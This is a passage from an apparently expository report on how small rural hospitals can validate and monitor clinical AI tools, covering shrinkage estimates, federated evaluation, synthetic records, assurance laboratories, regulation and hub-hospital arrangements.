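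Shrinkage improves the estimates for most sites. If the true rates across the network average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a raw estimate from 20 cases is typically wrong by about 9 points, and the hierarchical estimate by about 4. A result of 60% from 20 cases is usually due to bad luck at an ordinary site.

Pooling can delay the detection of a tool that really is failing at one site. In the network just described, only about one site in 30,000 would have a true sensitivity of 60% or less, so the model treats such a result as almost certainly chance. If the tool does catch only 60% of cases at the small hospital, the adjusted estimate will take almost five years to fall to 70%. A hospital should therefore look at its raw result as well as the adjusted one, and review the eight missed cases whatever the model estimates.

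The standard deviation between sites is also hard to measure in a small network. Even with exact sensitivities for five sites, a measured standard deviation of 5 points would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 3 to 14. In the table, doubling the true standard deviation from 5 to 10 points raises the small hospital's chance of a serious shortfall from 7% to 45%.

Hierarchical models do little to solve the shortage of skilled staff. The panel thought building them would take statisticians with doctorates, powerful computers and probably a national effort. Using the results is much easier. The panel suggested publishing the weights and averages so that each provider could calculate its own score. The four steps above take a few minutes with a calculator.

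The panel's advice did not settle how to handle low case counts, even for ordinary quality measures. The National Quality Forum's *2020 Final Recommendations Report* (2020) repeats that advice and notes that, according to public comments, six measures in a core set chosen for rural care might still have too few cases in some areas.

### When small hospitals are assumed to be average

Shrinkage can give wrong estimates for a whole group of sites if the group differs from the network average. This happened on Hospital Compare, a Medicare website that reported how many heart attack patients died within 30 days at each hospital. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, examined the website's method using 377,615 admissions to 4,289 hospitals. Half of the hospitals had 79 cases or fewer over two and a half years.

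The website's hierarchical model pulled small hospitals' results towards the national average, so almost all of them appeared average after adjustment for how ill their patients were. No single small hospital had enough cases to contradict this, but together they did, and George and colleagues found that their patients' risk of death was well above the national average. Chicago Booth's summary of the research, *How Health-Insurance Subsidies Can Help Patients and Hospitals*, gives average death rates of 28% at small hospitals and 12% at large ones. Sicker patients may explain some of that gap, but earlier studies that adjusted for patients' risks also generally found higher death rates at hospitals with few cases. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, had already concluded that the model underestimated this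 difference.

The same thing could happen with a sepsis tool. Suppose a large network's average sensitivity is 80%, but the tool catches only 65% of cases at each of its twenty small hospitals. If the standard deviation between hospitals is 5 points, the model's estimate for a typical small hospital would be about 77%. Combining the results from all twenty would reveal the error, because the tool would have caught 260 of 400 cases, with an interval from 60% to 70%.

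George and colleagues recommend checking a model's predictions against later outcomes. They fitted models to two years of data, predicted the following six months, and compared the predictions for groups of hospitals with what happened. The predictions improved when they added hospital characteristics, including the number of cases, nurse staffing and the ability to perform heart procedures. The model then pulled estimates for small hospitals towards the average for similar hospitals instead of the national average.

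This distortion may be limited to hospitals with few cases. *Improving the Accuracy of Hospital Report Cards* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020) compared Medicare's usual method with one that takes the number of cases into account. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (2020), the two methods gave broadly similar star ratings to all but the lowest-volume hospitals. The abstract concludes that the usual method does not distort ratings as long as a hospital has more than 25 cases, Medicare's minimum for publication. The invented small hospital, with 20 sepsis cases a year, is below that minimum.

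It is also unclear whether AI tools perform better or worse at small hospitals. The first version of Epic's sepsis tool tended to do better at hospitals with less sepsis, so pulling a small hospital's estimate towards the average could make the tool look worse than it is. The National Quality Forum's panel warned against using case volume just because it is easy to obtain, and preferred characteristics closely linked to the outcome. For a sepsis tool, one such characteristic might be whether the laboratory is open at night.

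### Sharing results instead of records

Hospitals may be unwilling or unable to send patient records to each other. In a federated evaluation, the records stay where they are and only the results travel. For the sepsis tool, it could work like this:

1. The hospitals agree on a definition of sepsis, a version of the tool and an alert threshold.
2. Each hospital runs the same program on its own records.
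3. It sends a coordinator four counts: sepsis cases flagged and missed, and other patients flagged and not flagged.
4. The coordinator adds up the counts or enters them into a hierarchical model.

This gives exactly the same sensitivity as sharing the records would. The C-statistic is harder to pool because it compares patients across hospitals. Each hospital would have to send the number of patients at every score, and at a small hospital many of those numbers would be one or two, which could identify a patient.

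In *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*, the researchers could not calculate sensitivity directly in the federated setting, because that requires individual patients' outcomes. They instead applied the federated model to a central copy of the data. A network without a central copy would have to ask each site to count its own hits and misses, and the hospitals need to plan for these counts from the start.

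Sharing summaries can also make subgroup checks more precise. In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) developed a method for organisations that bought the same AI model. Each organisation shares only the model's average error and the number of cases in each group, such as women over 64, and an estimate of how much individual results vary. The method then adjusts a small group's average error using results from related groups, such as other women or other people over 64, and from the same group at other organisations.

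Khodak and colleagues tested this on census data. They trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then treated the other states and Puerto Rico as 50 separate customers. When each customer had only a tenth of its data, the method typically halved the error in the estimates compared with measuring each group separately, and it did worse for only two of the 50. Even when just two customers took part, it did better than methods that used one customer's data alone, which is encouraging for small networks. But the method makes groups look more alike than they are, and they warn that this could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. Shrinkage between sites poses the same danger for a remote hospital worried about one group of patients.

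Other federated studies are about training a shared model rather than checking one. The most relevant to sites with few cases is *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026), which used data from 66,166 heart operations at 31 US hospitals to build models that predict kidney injury after surgery. For 23 of the hospitals, it compared three approaches: training a model on the hospital's own patients, sharing each hospital's model once so that a second model could combine all their predictions, and pooling the hospitals' records.

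For kidney injury of any severity, the C-statistic in later patients was 0.77 for the local models, 0.83 for the federated model and 0.86 for the pooled one. The pooled or federated approach outperformed the local model at every hospital, and hospitals with few cases gained most. Five hospitals had too few cases to train a local model. The C-statistic exceeded 0.80 at four of those five with the pooled model and at three with the federated model. A network of just four hospitals achieved about half the total gain, so a small partnership may be worthwhile.

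These results provide little evidence about remote hospitals. Academic hospitals supplied 98% of the cases, and a hospital that performs heart surgery is rarely small in other respects. Cao and colleagues also checked calibration only across whole groups of hospitals, so they could have missed poor calibration at individual sites. A shared model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated at a particular hospital. The review *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* describes a 16-hospital study of heart valve replacement in which this seems to have happened. The federated model discriminated about as well as one trained on centralized data, but its calibration varied between outside hospitals.

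Each site therefore still has to test the shared model on its own patients. *FedMann*, a feasibility study on a type of blood cancer, shows a simple way to do so. People coordinated the exchange of models by hand. Each site tested its own model, the shared model and the other site's model on the same patients, whom it had kept out of training. Two small hospitals could probably copy this, but if each has 20 events and keeps half of them for testing, it will compare the models on just ten events.

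*The HALO Model* (2026), a framework rather than a trial, proposes also using federated networks for ongoing checks, including checks for drift and subgroup differences. Such a network would supply more cases, but someone at every site would still have to run the program, explain odd results and find the missing outcomes.

### Two small hospitals in Tennessee

*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) tests whether belonging to a large system solves a small hospital's shortage of cases. The study covers a network in Middle Tennessee made up of an urban academic hospital and two smaller hospitals in mostly rural communities. Both smaller hospitals qualify for federal rural health funding and are in counties with fewer than 250 people per square mile, though that limit would include counties much more densely populated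 than a remote region.

The hospitals already used the LACE+ index, which predicts whether a patient will die or have an unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving. Brown and colleagues collected its predictions from August 2021 to December 2024, then used Riley and colleagues' sample size guidelines to calculate how many patients each hospital needed to recalibrate it. The last column of the table divides the number needed by the number of predictions in 2024.

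| Hospital | C-statistic | Patients needed | Patients available | Time to collect enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban main hospital | 0.63 | 14,244 | 42,303 | under 4 months |
| Larger rural site | 0.68 | 16,461 | 3,187 | 3½ years |
| Smaller rural site | 0.56 | 15,299 | 905 | almost 10 years |

Brown and colleagues recalibrated the index with one year's data and tested it on the next year's, three times over. Each recalibration fitted only two numbers, an intercept and a slope. They compared four sources of data for the fit:

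- the main hospital's patients
- all three hospitals' patients combined
- the site's own patients
- the site's own patients, copied at random until there were enough, which is known as oversampling

The main hospital's adjustment worked less well at the two rural sites than at the main hospital. Combining all the data barely changed this. Belonging to a large system gave the rural sites thousands of extra cases, but the main hospital supplied between 88% and 97% of the combined records, so the rural sites had almost no influence on the result.

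Using only a site's own patients brought calibration closer to the ideal, but the results varied more from year to year. Brown and colleagues report that oversampling successfully recalibrated the index at the larger rural site but did not produce the same improvement at the smaller one. They suspect that copying so few records so many times made the adjustment fit the quirks of those patients.

It is unclear why oversampling would help. Copying every record the same number of times does not change the best-fitting line, and copying records at random changes it slightly, as often for the worse as for the better. Some fitting methods make smaller adjustments when there are few records, and extra copies would weaken that limit, so a real effect is possible. But with only three yearly tests, the improvement at the larger site could also be due to chance.

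Copying records is much more dangerous when a hospital uses them to measure accuracy. If the small hospital copies each of its 20 sepsis cases 20 times, the tool will appear to have caught 320 of 400. The usual formula then gives an interval from 76% to 84%, the same as at the large hospital. But the small hospital has observed only 20 patients, so the correct interval is still 58% to 92%.

The study also compared only the two extremes of pooling. It used either combined data, in which every patient had equal weight and the large hospital therefore dominated, or local data alone. A hierarchical model seems the obvious method to try next, because it would give each rural site its own adjustment and use data from the other sites only to stabilize it.

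### Synthetic records in intensive care

Brown and colleagues also tested synthetic records, which software generates for invented patients after learning the patterns in real records. They did this in a simulation, using a public database of intensive care admissions to 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, because they lacked direct access to all of the index's inputs in Tennessee.

In each simulated network, the researchers trained a model on a main site's patients to predict death in intensive care. They used 2014 data to recalibrate it for three satellite sites, then tested it on 2015 data. In one version, they formed each site by merging hospitals of similar size within a region. In the other, each site was a single hospital with at least 500 training records, and they drew a new set of hospitals for each of five runs.

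The researchers tried three kinds of generator. The first is a statistical method that imitates the distribution of each variable and the relationships between variables. The second uses two neural networks, one that generates records and one that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The third compresses real records and rebuilds them with random variation.

The score is the distance of the measured intercept and slope from their ideal values of 0 and 1, so lower is better. For example, a slope of 0.8 with an intercept of 0 would score 0.2. The table covers the satellite sites in the Northeast and the South that had too few records. The last column gives the best score among the three generators, each trained on all the sites' records.

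| Satellite site | Own records | Main site's records | All records combined | Oversampled | Best synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, South 3 | 0.77 | 0.20 | **0.16** | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Merged, Northeast 1 | **0.21** | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Merged, Northeast 2 | **0.20** | 1.07 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Merged, Northeast 3 | **0.50** | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Single, Northeast 1 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.39 | **0.31** |
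| Single, Northeast 2 | 0.78 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.78 | **0.70** |
| Single, Northeast 3 | **0.53** | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Single, South 1 | **0.32** | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Single, South 2 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 0.79 | **0.62** |
| Single, South 3 | **0.58** | 1.52 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 1.17 |

These scores give little support to the conclusion in Brown and colleagues' abstract that synthetic data from neural networks was the most effective way to improve calibration. A site's own records did best in six of the ten rows, synthetic records in three and the combined records in one. In each row where synthetic records did best, their confidence interval overlapped the next best method's.

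The comparison also favours synthetic records because it uses whichever generator scored best. A hospital would have to choose a generator in advance and could end up with a much worse one. At the third merged site in the Northeast, the three generators scored 0.53, 1.14 and 2.40.

The article's text is also inconsistent with its table on the single hospitals in the South. According to the text, synthetic records did best at the main site and at satellites 1 and 3, while local records did best at satellite 2. In the table, synthetic records did best only at satellite 2. The difference may arise because Brown and colleagues also tested other ways of using synthetic records, including mixing them with copies of real ones, and give the full results in a supplement.

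Oversampling again made almost no difference. Its score was always within 0.05 of the score for the site's own records and usually slightly worse, as expected if copies contain no new information.

Local records did not work best at the smallest merged site in the South. It had 3,242 records and needed 5,787, and its own records scored worse than the main site's (0.77 against 0.20). This is possibly because its patients changed. Admissions rose from 3,242 in 2014 to 5,840 in 2015, so the earlier patients may have been a poor guide to the later ones. A rule that local data is best would have failed there, and so would a rule that synthetic data can fill the gap.

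The simulation shows more clearly that a small site shouldn't simply adopt the main hospital's adjustment, which scored worst in nine of the ten rows. It is less informative about very small hospitals, because every satellite had at least 500 training records from intensive care alone, while the invented small hospital admits 900 patients a year to all its wards. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that the merged sites in the Northeast had too few patients for a robust test.

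### What synthetic records can and cannot add

Synthetic records can sometimes help to build a model. In *Augmenting small tabular health data for training prognostic ensemble machine learning models*, Liu, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) drew samples of 20 to 50,000 patients from 13 large health datasets, added synthetic patients, and tested the resulting models on real patients they had set aside. The additions helped with only some datasets, mainly those where the original model discriminated poorly and some variables had many categories. In seven small datasets, they raised the C-statistic by an average of about 16%. The smallest gain was from 0.71 to 0.75 and the largest from 0.51 to 0.73.

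In those seven datasets, synthetic patients helped more than copies of real ones, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the synthetic patients' greater variety. A model trained on very few patients can fit their peculiarities instead of general patterns, and adding slightly different synthetic patients makes this less likely. They could also make recalibration less sensitive to a few unusual cases.

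Generating invented cases from a small hospital's records adds no evidence about its patients. Suppose the tool really catches 60% of sepsis cases there, but by luck it caught 16 of this year's 20. If a generator learned from those 20 and produced 400 invented cases, the tool would catch about 80% of them. If none of the 20 patients also had kidney failure, the generator couldn't learn from them how the tool handles such patients. It could learn from other hospitals' records instead, but the invented cases would then reflect how the tool works at those hospitals.

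Neither study shows that synthetic records can replace real ones for validating a tool. Liu and colleagues studied training, and Brown and colleagues left validation with synthetic data out of scope. If a supplier reports that it tested a tool on 10,000 patients "like yours", a small hospital should ask how many were real and how many came from places like its own.

Generating synthetic data also requires skills and computing power that a small hospital is unlikely to have. Brown and colleagues suggest that the main hospital could collect the satellites' records, train one generator on all of them and send synthetic patient records back to each site. But the main hospital would then already hold the real records and could use them directly in a hierarchical model, which would also show how uncertain each site's estimate remains.

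## Sharing the work of oversight, and who should carry it

Hospitals that pool their data still have to decide who will review the records, who will pay and who may switch a tool off. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, give the simplest answer, which is that each hospital should test its own tools. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

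1. A tool's accuracy differs from place to place and changes over time.
2. Only a hospital's own data can show how accurate the tool is there.
3. Every hospital should therefore validate a tool before using it, and keep repeating the validation.

The first premise is well supported. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give three reasons: patients differ, hospitals measure things in different ways, and both change over time. Youssef and colleagues remark that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that would need explaining. They also point out that staff at two hospitals may respond differently to the same output, and a test at one hospital cannot show how staff at the other will respond.

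### Can every hospital do it?

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that every hospital can run these tests. All six writers work at Stanford, Oxford or Duke, where that is reasonable.

They suggest silent mode, a method that suits hospitals with little past data. The tool scores real patients but staff do not see the scores, and the hospital later compares them with the patients' outcomes. Because nobody acts on the scores, they cannot change those outcomes. Youssef and colleagues add that even a small amount of data from a short period can help adapt a tool to a hospital.

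A short silent test would expose some faults. In three months, the hypothetical small hospital would admit 225 patients, enough to show if blood counts were not reaching the sepsis tool or if it was flagging a third of all patients. But only about five would have sepsis. If the tool flagged four of the five, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 38% to 96%. Adjusting the tool to fit five cases could easily make it worse, and the Tennessee results show how unstable such adjustments can be even with hundreds of patients.

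*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching the amount of validation to how widely a hospital or network will use a tool and how serious the consequences are, instead of setting one minimum for everyone. This would help a small clinic with a scheduling tool, but not much with a sepsis tool, because a missed case is as dangerous in a small hospital as in a large one.

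The second premise, however, allows the work to be shared, because it concerns whose data the test needs, not who analyses them. A nurse or statistician 200 miles away could validate a tool on the small hospital's records if she had access to them. That would ease the shortage of staff, but not of cases.

The table compares local testing with the three main ways of moving the work elsewhere.

| Who checks | Who pays | Who sees patient data | Who can stop the tool | Who answers for harm |
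|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each site | The site | The site | The site, if it controls the software | The clinician and the site |
| A testing laboratory | The supplier, in the first such service | The hospitals that provide test data | The site or the supplier | The clinician and the site; unclear for the laboratory |
| A larger partner hospital | The partner or its members | The site and the partner | Often the partner | The clinician and the site; unclear for the partner |
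| The supplier, under legal duties | The supplier, which may raise its prices | The supplier, as far as contracts allow | The supplier, the site or a regulator | Unclear how the supplier and the site share it |

The last column is the least certain. Huang and colleagues describe liability for AI-influenced harm as largely unresolved, and note that rural providers have less access to lawyers. Until courts or legislators settle this, the clinician who acted on the output and the hospital where the harm occurred are the obvious ones to blame, even if someone else tested the tool.

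### The plan for testing laboratories

Nigam Shah, who co-wrote the argument for local validation, also led the best-known proposal for sharing the work. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) observed that the United States had no public, nationwide way to evaluate health AI objectively and track its consequences. They proposed a public-private partnership to set up laboratories that would do this. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development*, they also considered local, commercial and government-run laboratories, and helping developers test locally.

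Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* explains that smaller hospital systems would be at a disadvantage if every provider had to build its own laboratory. But the tools a national network approved would probably fall short if the network ignored how local providers work.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, took up the plan. It expected to have about 30 laboratories within the year and publish report cards, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. The laboratories would evaluate tools before, during and after their introduction. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said they would have no "commercial entanglements" with the suppliers whose models they tested, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*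 (2024).

The first service that CHAI certified, after 16 months of work, was much narrower. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes how a software company, BeeKeeperAI, would let developers test heart failure models on data from Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta. The developers would pay, and each could decide whether to publish its results. The service had no models to test when it opened. Mount Sinai was an investor in BeeKeeperAI, which gave the hospital an interest in the testing business but did not tie it to the developers being tested.

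The service could not validate a tool on a hospital's own data. CHAI also had no candidates for further services in the Mountain West, the Pacific Northwest or the Southwest, which include some of the most sparsely populated parts of the country. Because developers could withhold poor results, a small hospital searching the registry might have seen mostly good ones.

Federal health officials then opposed the plan. The deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure new companies to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*, which reported that two laboratories had been certified by then. In Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, health department leaders wrote that they would not make taxpayers fund such laboratories. CHAI has since scrapped them, Fierce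 Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports. NIH, the federal medical research agency, has run pilots for its own assurance laboratory, but that laboratory is meant to support researchers, not hospitals that buy tools.

Even a successful testing laboratory would have met only part of a small hospital's need. Suppose one had tested the sepsis tool on 400 cases and found a sensitivity between 76% and 84%. The hospital could have combined that evidence with its own 20 cases, but it would still have had to check for itself whether its patients' lab results reached the software and whether anyone answered the alerts at night.

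### Putting more of the duty on suppliers

Huang and colleagues, writing for the National Rural Health Association, want suppliers and regulators to do more before a tool reaches a small hospital. They propose mandatory federal standards for developing, validating and marketing AI medical devices, and incentives for suppliers to test their tools in rural places. They also want a clearer division of responsibility among hospitals, clinicians and manufacturers. They suggest that states require independent validation of any AI tool that Medicaid pays for, including a check on whether it suits rural use.

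The best argument for this approach is that a supplier may be the only party in contact with enough small sites. If 200 hospitals like the invented one used the same sepsis tool, together they would see 4,000 cases a year. A sensitivity of 80% would then have an interval of about 79% to 81%, and the supplier could report separate figures for hospitals without a laboratory at night. The hospitals would still have to establish which patients had sepsis, but none would need a statistician.

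The supplier would be judging its own product, which is an obvious weakness. Independent tests of Epic's tools have sometimes produced much lower figures than the company's own, so the demand for independent validation is sensible. But with CHAI's laboratories gone, it is unclear who would do it. A rule tied to Medicaid payment might also miss a sepsis score that comes with the record system, because nobody bills for it separately.

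The association is itself connected to a supplier, Viz.ai, with which it produces training material. Its proposals would mostly add to suppliers' duties, though, so they don't seem designed to benefit suppliers.

### What the law requires in October 2026

Several US agencies each govern part of an AI tool's life, and none is responsible for all of it, according to Conteh and colleagues, whose search of the rules ended in January 2026.

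Since January 2025, the rule on decision-support software has required suppliers of certified record systems to give users information about predictive tools, such as how the developer tested them. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed removing much of this requirement, so a hospital would be wise to require the same information in its contract.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices mainly before they go on sale. It can approve a plan for later changes in advance, which lets a supplier update a device within agreed limits. Huang and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on AI that adapts after approval is not binding. Hospitals have one firm duty, which comes from older device rules. If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, they must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. This duty is of little use when a sepsis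 tool fails to raise an alert and nobody connects the death with that failure.

Since May 2025, a civil rights rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by decision-support tools. When it issued the rule, the health department said it might consider a provider's size and resources in judging those efforts. A hospital too small to measure a tool's accuracy for a minority group could still ask the supplier for results and keep a record of the answer.

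State laws vary. California requires disclaimers on AI-written health messages and requires a licensed physician to make the final decision on whether treatment is medically necessary. Colorado's revised AI law largely exempts health providers covered by the federal privacy law, as well as devices the FDA regulates, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. This exemption reduces paperwork as much for large hospitals as for small ones.

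The European Union's AI Act places duties on users as well as suppliers. A hospital or council using a high-risk system will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these and the Act's other high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date covers uses such as deciding who receives public benefits, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

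The Act's concessions to small organisations mostly concern suppliers' paperwork and the size of fines. Users with few events have the same monitoring duty as other users, but the Act does not require any particular number of cases, so a small clinic could probably comply and still know very little about its tool's accuracy.

### A template, a committee and a certificate

Much of the available help is guidance for hospitals that will do the work themselves. For a very small hospital, the most useful is probably the *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals*, published in August 2026 by the Kansas Health Institute, a nonpartisan research organisation. It accompanies a policy template that hospitals complete by ticking boxes and filling in names. The institute's time estimates for the core sections add up to between 7½ and 11 hours of one person's work, excluding meetings and approvals.

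KHI asks hospitals to register every AI tool, including those that come with the record system, such as Epic's sepsis model. This would stop a tool from going live without anyone having decided to use it. KHI acknowledges that many critical access hospitals cannot run their own validation studies. It advises them to ask whether the supplier has tested the tool in comparable places and to record the answer, even if it is "not tested". It warns against treating sparse local data as a sign of low risk, since people may rarely use a service because they cannot reach it.

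In a small hospital, one or two people may fill every role in the policy. KHI accepts this, provided the hospital records who does what and names a backup for critical functions. But the policy requires clinical, technical, compliance and executive approval of a high-risk tool, and if the same person gives several of these approvals, the four signatures offer less protection than they appear to. An outside reviewer for high-risk tools, perhaps from a neighbouring hospital, would restore some independence.

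Some of KHI's checks also need more cases than a small hospital has. KHI wants senior clinicians to look for differences in outcomes between groups of patients at least twice a year. The invented hospital would see only ten sepsis cases between reviews. That is too few for such a comparison, but reading the cases could still reveal individual errors.

North Country Hospital in Newport, Vermont, shows how a critical access hospital can organise such reviews. The next hospital is about 45 minutes away, and it has no data science department. Batchelder and Dale, in *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, describe how the hospital was considering note-writing software in early 2025 when its doctors asked whether patients had to consent. The ethics committee recommended that they should, and that the hospital create a separate committee for AI. A request now goes through these steps:

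1. The department that wants a tool completes a form on its purpose, data, risks, cost and human oversight.
2. The supplier answers questions about validation, bias, security and maintenance.
3. The committee classifies the tool and recommends approval, conditional approval or deferral. Administrative tools that play no part in patient care can take a faster route.
4. A named "business owner" measures the results and reports back. The hospital reevaluates the tool every year and after major upgrades.

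The committee has already decided how patients consent to recorded appointments and how they can opt out. Batchelder and Dale don't report how many tools it has turned down or how accurate the tools are, so their account is evidence that a small hospital can run such a process, but not that the process catches errors. The weakest point of the process may be the business owner, who could be the person who asked for the tool. A nurse from another department might report the tool's failures more freely.

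The Joint Commission, which accredits most large US health systems, launched a voluntary certificate for responsible AI use in June 2026. Critical access hospitals can apply, including those the Commission does not accredit (Joint Commission, 2026). The certificate covers governance, data, bias, monitoring and training, but it certifies the organisation and not its tools, so a hospital could hold it without anyone knowing how many sepsis cases its tool misses.

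Five days before the certificate launched, CHAI (2026) issued playbooks on eight subjects, from risk assessment to managing suppliers, as a framework for earning it. CHAI intends them for organisations "regardless of resource level". In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, Olsen (2026) reports that the Joint Commission's leaders likewise say their certificate should work for small rural clinics. TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* reports that the first organisation to earn it, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, has 18 hospitals and already had several AI committees. Its certification therefore doesn't show whether a hospital with 25 beds could meet the requirements.

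Companies with something to sell have paid for some of this advice. The consultancy Symphonic sponsored the article on North Country Hospital, and Symphonic's founder co-wrote it. Microsoft is one of CHAI's backers and also sponsored AHA's *Closing the Digital Divide*, an early 2026 round table of rural hospital leaders in which a Microsoft employee took part. Healthworks, the nonprofit arm of the Kansas Hospital Association, funded KHI's guide. Healthworks does not sell AI, but hospitals have an interest in rules that are not too demanding.

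Sponsored advice can still be good. For example, the round table recommends testing suppliers' claims and trying a tool on a small scale first. But both sponsored publications warn that rural hospitals may fall behind if they are slow to adopt AI, and this warning also serves the sponsors' interests. The round table also recommends revalidating every tool each year, although, according to the introduction, rural hospitals often have too few patients to adapt or maintain a model.

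### A larger hospital as a hub

Many small hospitals already rely on a larger hospital for their electronic records, and the larger hospital could check their AI tools too. Suppose it has access to the records of twenty hospitals like the invented one. Checking the sepsis tool takes 126 hours a year at each small hospital. The larger hospital could take over 106 of those hours by reviewing records, tracing transferred patients, monitoring the inputs and rerunning old cases after updates. Each small hospital would spend the other 20 hours investigating missed cases and reporting to its committee.

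The hub's share comes to 2,120 hours a year, or about one full-time job. Sharing combines twenty small fractions of a job into one post that might attract applicants, though it does not reduce the work. If the small hospitals send their sickest patients to the hub, the hub will also have many of the outcomes missing from their records.

The round table included two hospitals that depend on a larger institution in this way. Iowa Specialty Hospital benefits from the University of Iowa's oversight and its evaluation of suppliers, according to the hospital's chief executive, Amy McDaniel. She described the hospital's own AI policies as "essentially at square one", so the hospital could not quickly replace what the university provides.

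She also said that Epic often tries new features at her hospital first, because a small site can move quickly. Once her hospital has worked through the problems, the larger system adopts the improved version. That may be a good way to find faults in a note-writing tool, because they show up in every note. It would be a bad way to test a sepsis tool, because the hospital with the fewest cases to reveal errors would get the least tested version.

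Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon has less control over its AI tools than it would like. Its medical staff president, Aaron Grigg, said the hospital that hosts its records sometimes introduces tools without a process for local input. When Grande Ronde wants a tool of its own, it may need the host's approval. WVU Medicine in West Virginia gives its member hospitals more freedom. A group from several professions writes policies for the whole system, but each hospital can decide how far to implement them.

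These descriptions come from participants, and none included a measured effect on accuracy or patient safety. The survey finding that hospitals in larger systems evaluate their tools more often is consistent with them, but it does not show that the evaluations at the smallest sites are done well. All the examples are American, and publicly run health services elsewhere may divide the work differently.

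Huang and colleagues propose federal grants for rural AI centres of excellence, which would act as hubs for research, training and good practice. Such a centre might suit independent hospitals that do not want to depend on a competitor, but it could only give advice unless it had access to their records.

### When the hub gets it wrong

The main objection to a hub is that it may put its own patients first. It might choose an alert threshold that suits a ward with doctors on duty all night, then apply it to a hospital with one nurse and a doctor at home. KHI warns that suppliers often calibrate alerts assuming staff can respond as fast as in larger systems. If the hub has 400 sepsis cases a year and a member hospital has 20, the member's difficulties will barely affect the network's average.

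A hub can also spread a mistake to every member. Suppose the hub and its twenty partners, with 800 sepsis cases a year between them, all install an update that cuts the tool's sensitivity from 80% to 60%. If nobody noticed for a year, the tool would miss 160 more cases, compared with four more if only one small hospital had installed the update.

But the network could detect the decline much sooner. Detecting a fall of that size takes about 29 cases, which the network would see in under two weeks and the small hospital in about 17 months. Either way, the tool would miss about six extra patients before the decline became apparent. A shared failure therefore need not harm more people than a local one, provided the hub reviews outcomes almost as they happen. Each month of delay would add about 13 missed cases across the network, so a hub that checks its figures once a year could do more harm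 than the arrangement it replaced.

Fast pooled monitoring does not help with a fault at one member hospital, such as a broken laboratory connection. To deal with such faults, the hub has to keep a separate chart for each hospital and send each one its own raw figures, including the missed cases. Members also need notice of updates and a say in setting the threshold.

The most important term in an agreement with a hub is probably the right to stop a tool locally. KHI's policy allows the chief medical officer to suspend a tool immediately if it becomes less accurate or endangers patients, and the head of IT can do so for security reasons. A hospital that gets its software from a host should be able to do this without waiting for the host's permission. If a doctor mistakenly suspended a good sepsis tool for a month, one or two patients would lose the chance of an early alert. That harm is real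 but limited, and the right to suspend gives some control to the people most likely to be blamed if a tool harms someone.

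## Deciding what to use when a tool cannot be fully checked

People in Hot Springs, South Dakota, a city of about 3,400, have to drive at least an hour for more advanced care. The six residents KFF Health News interviewed named cost or long waits as the biggest problem in rural health care. Someone there who needed an eye exam might well prefer imperfect software today to a specialist in four months.

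That preference is central to the strongest argument for using a tool nobody can fully check. The argument is that patients would otherwise face a long wait or no service, that a tool that did fairly well elsewhere is probably better than that, and that staff can correct its mistakes. Waiting for proof can also harm patients, because people lose their sight or die of sepsis while a hospital collects cases. Each of these claims is true of some tools in some places, but a hospital needs to check all of them for the tool it is considering.

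### The alternative may be a distant doctor

Eye screening for people with diabetes is a good test of the argument. Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, and early treatment prevents most of the resulting blindness. In autonomous screening, a staff member photographs the eyes and software gives a result without a doctor looking at the images. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that, in a trial of about 900 patients, the first such system approved in the United States detected 87% of those with the eye disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

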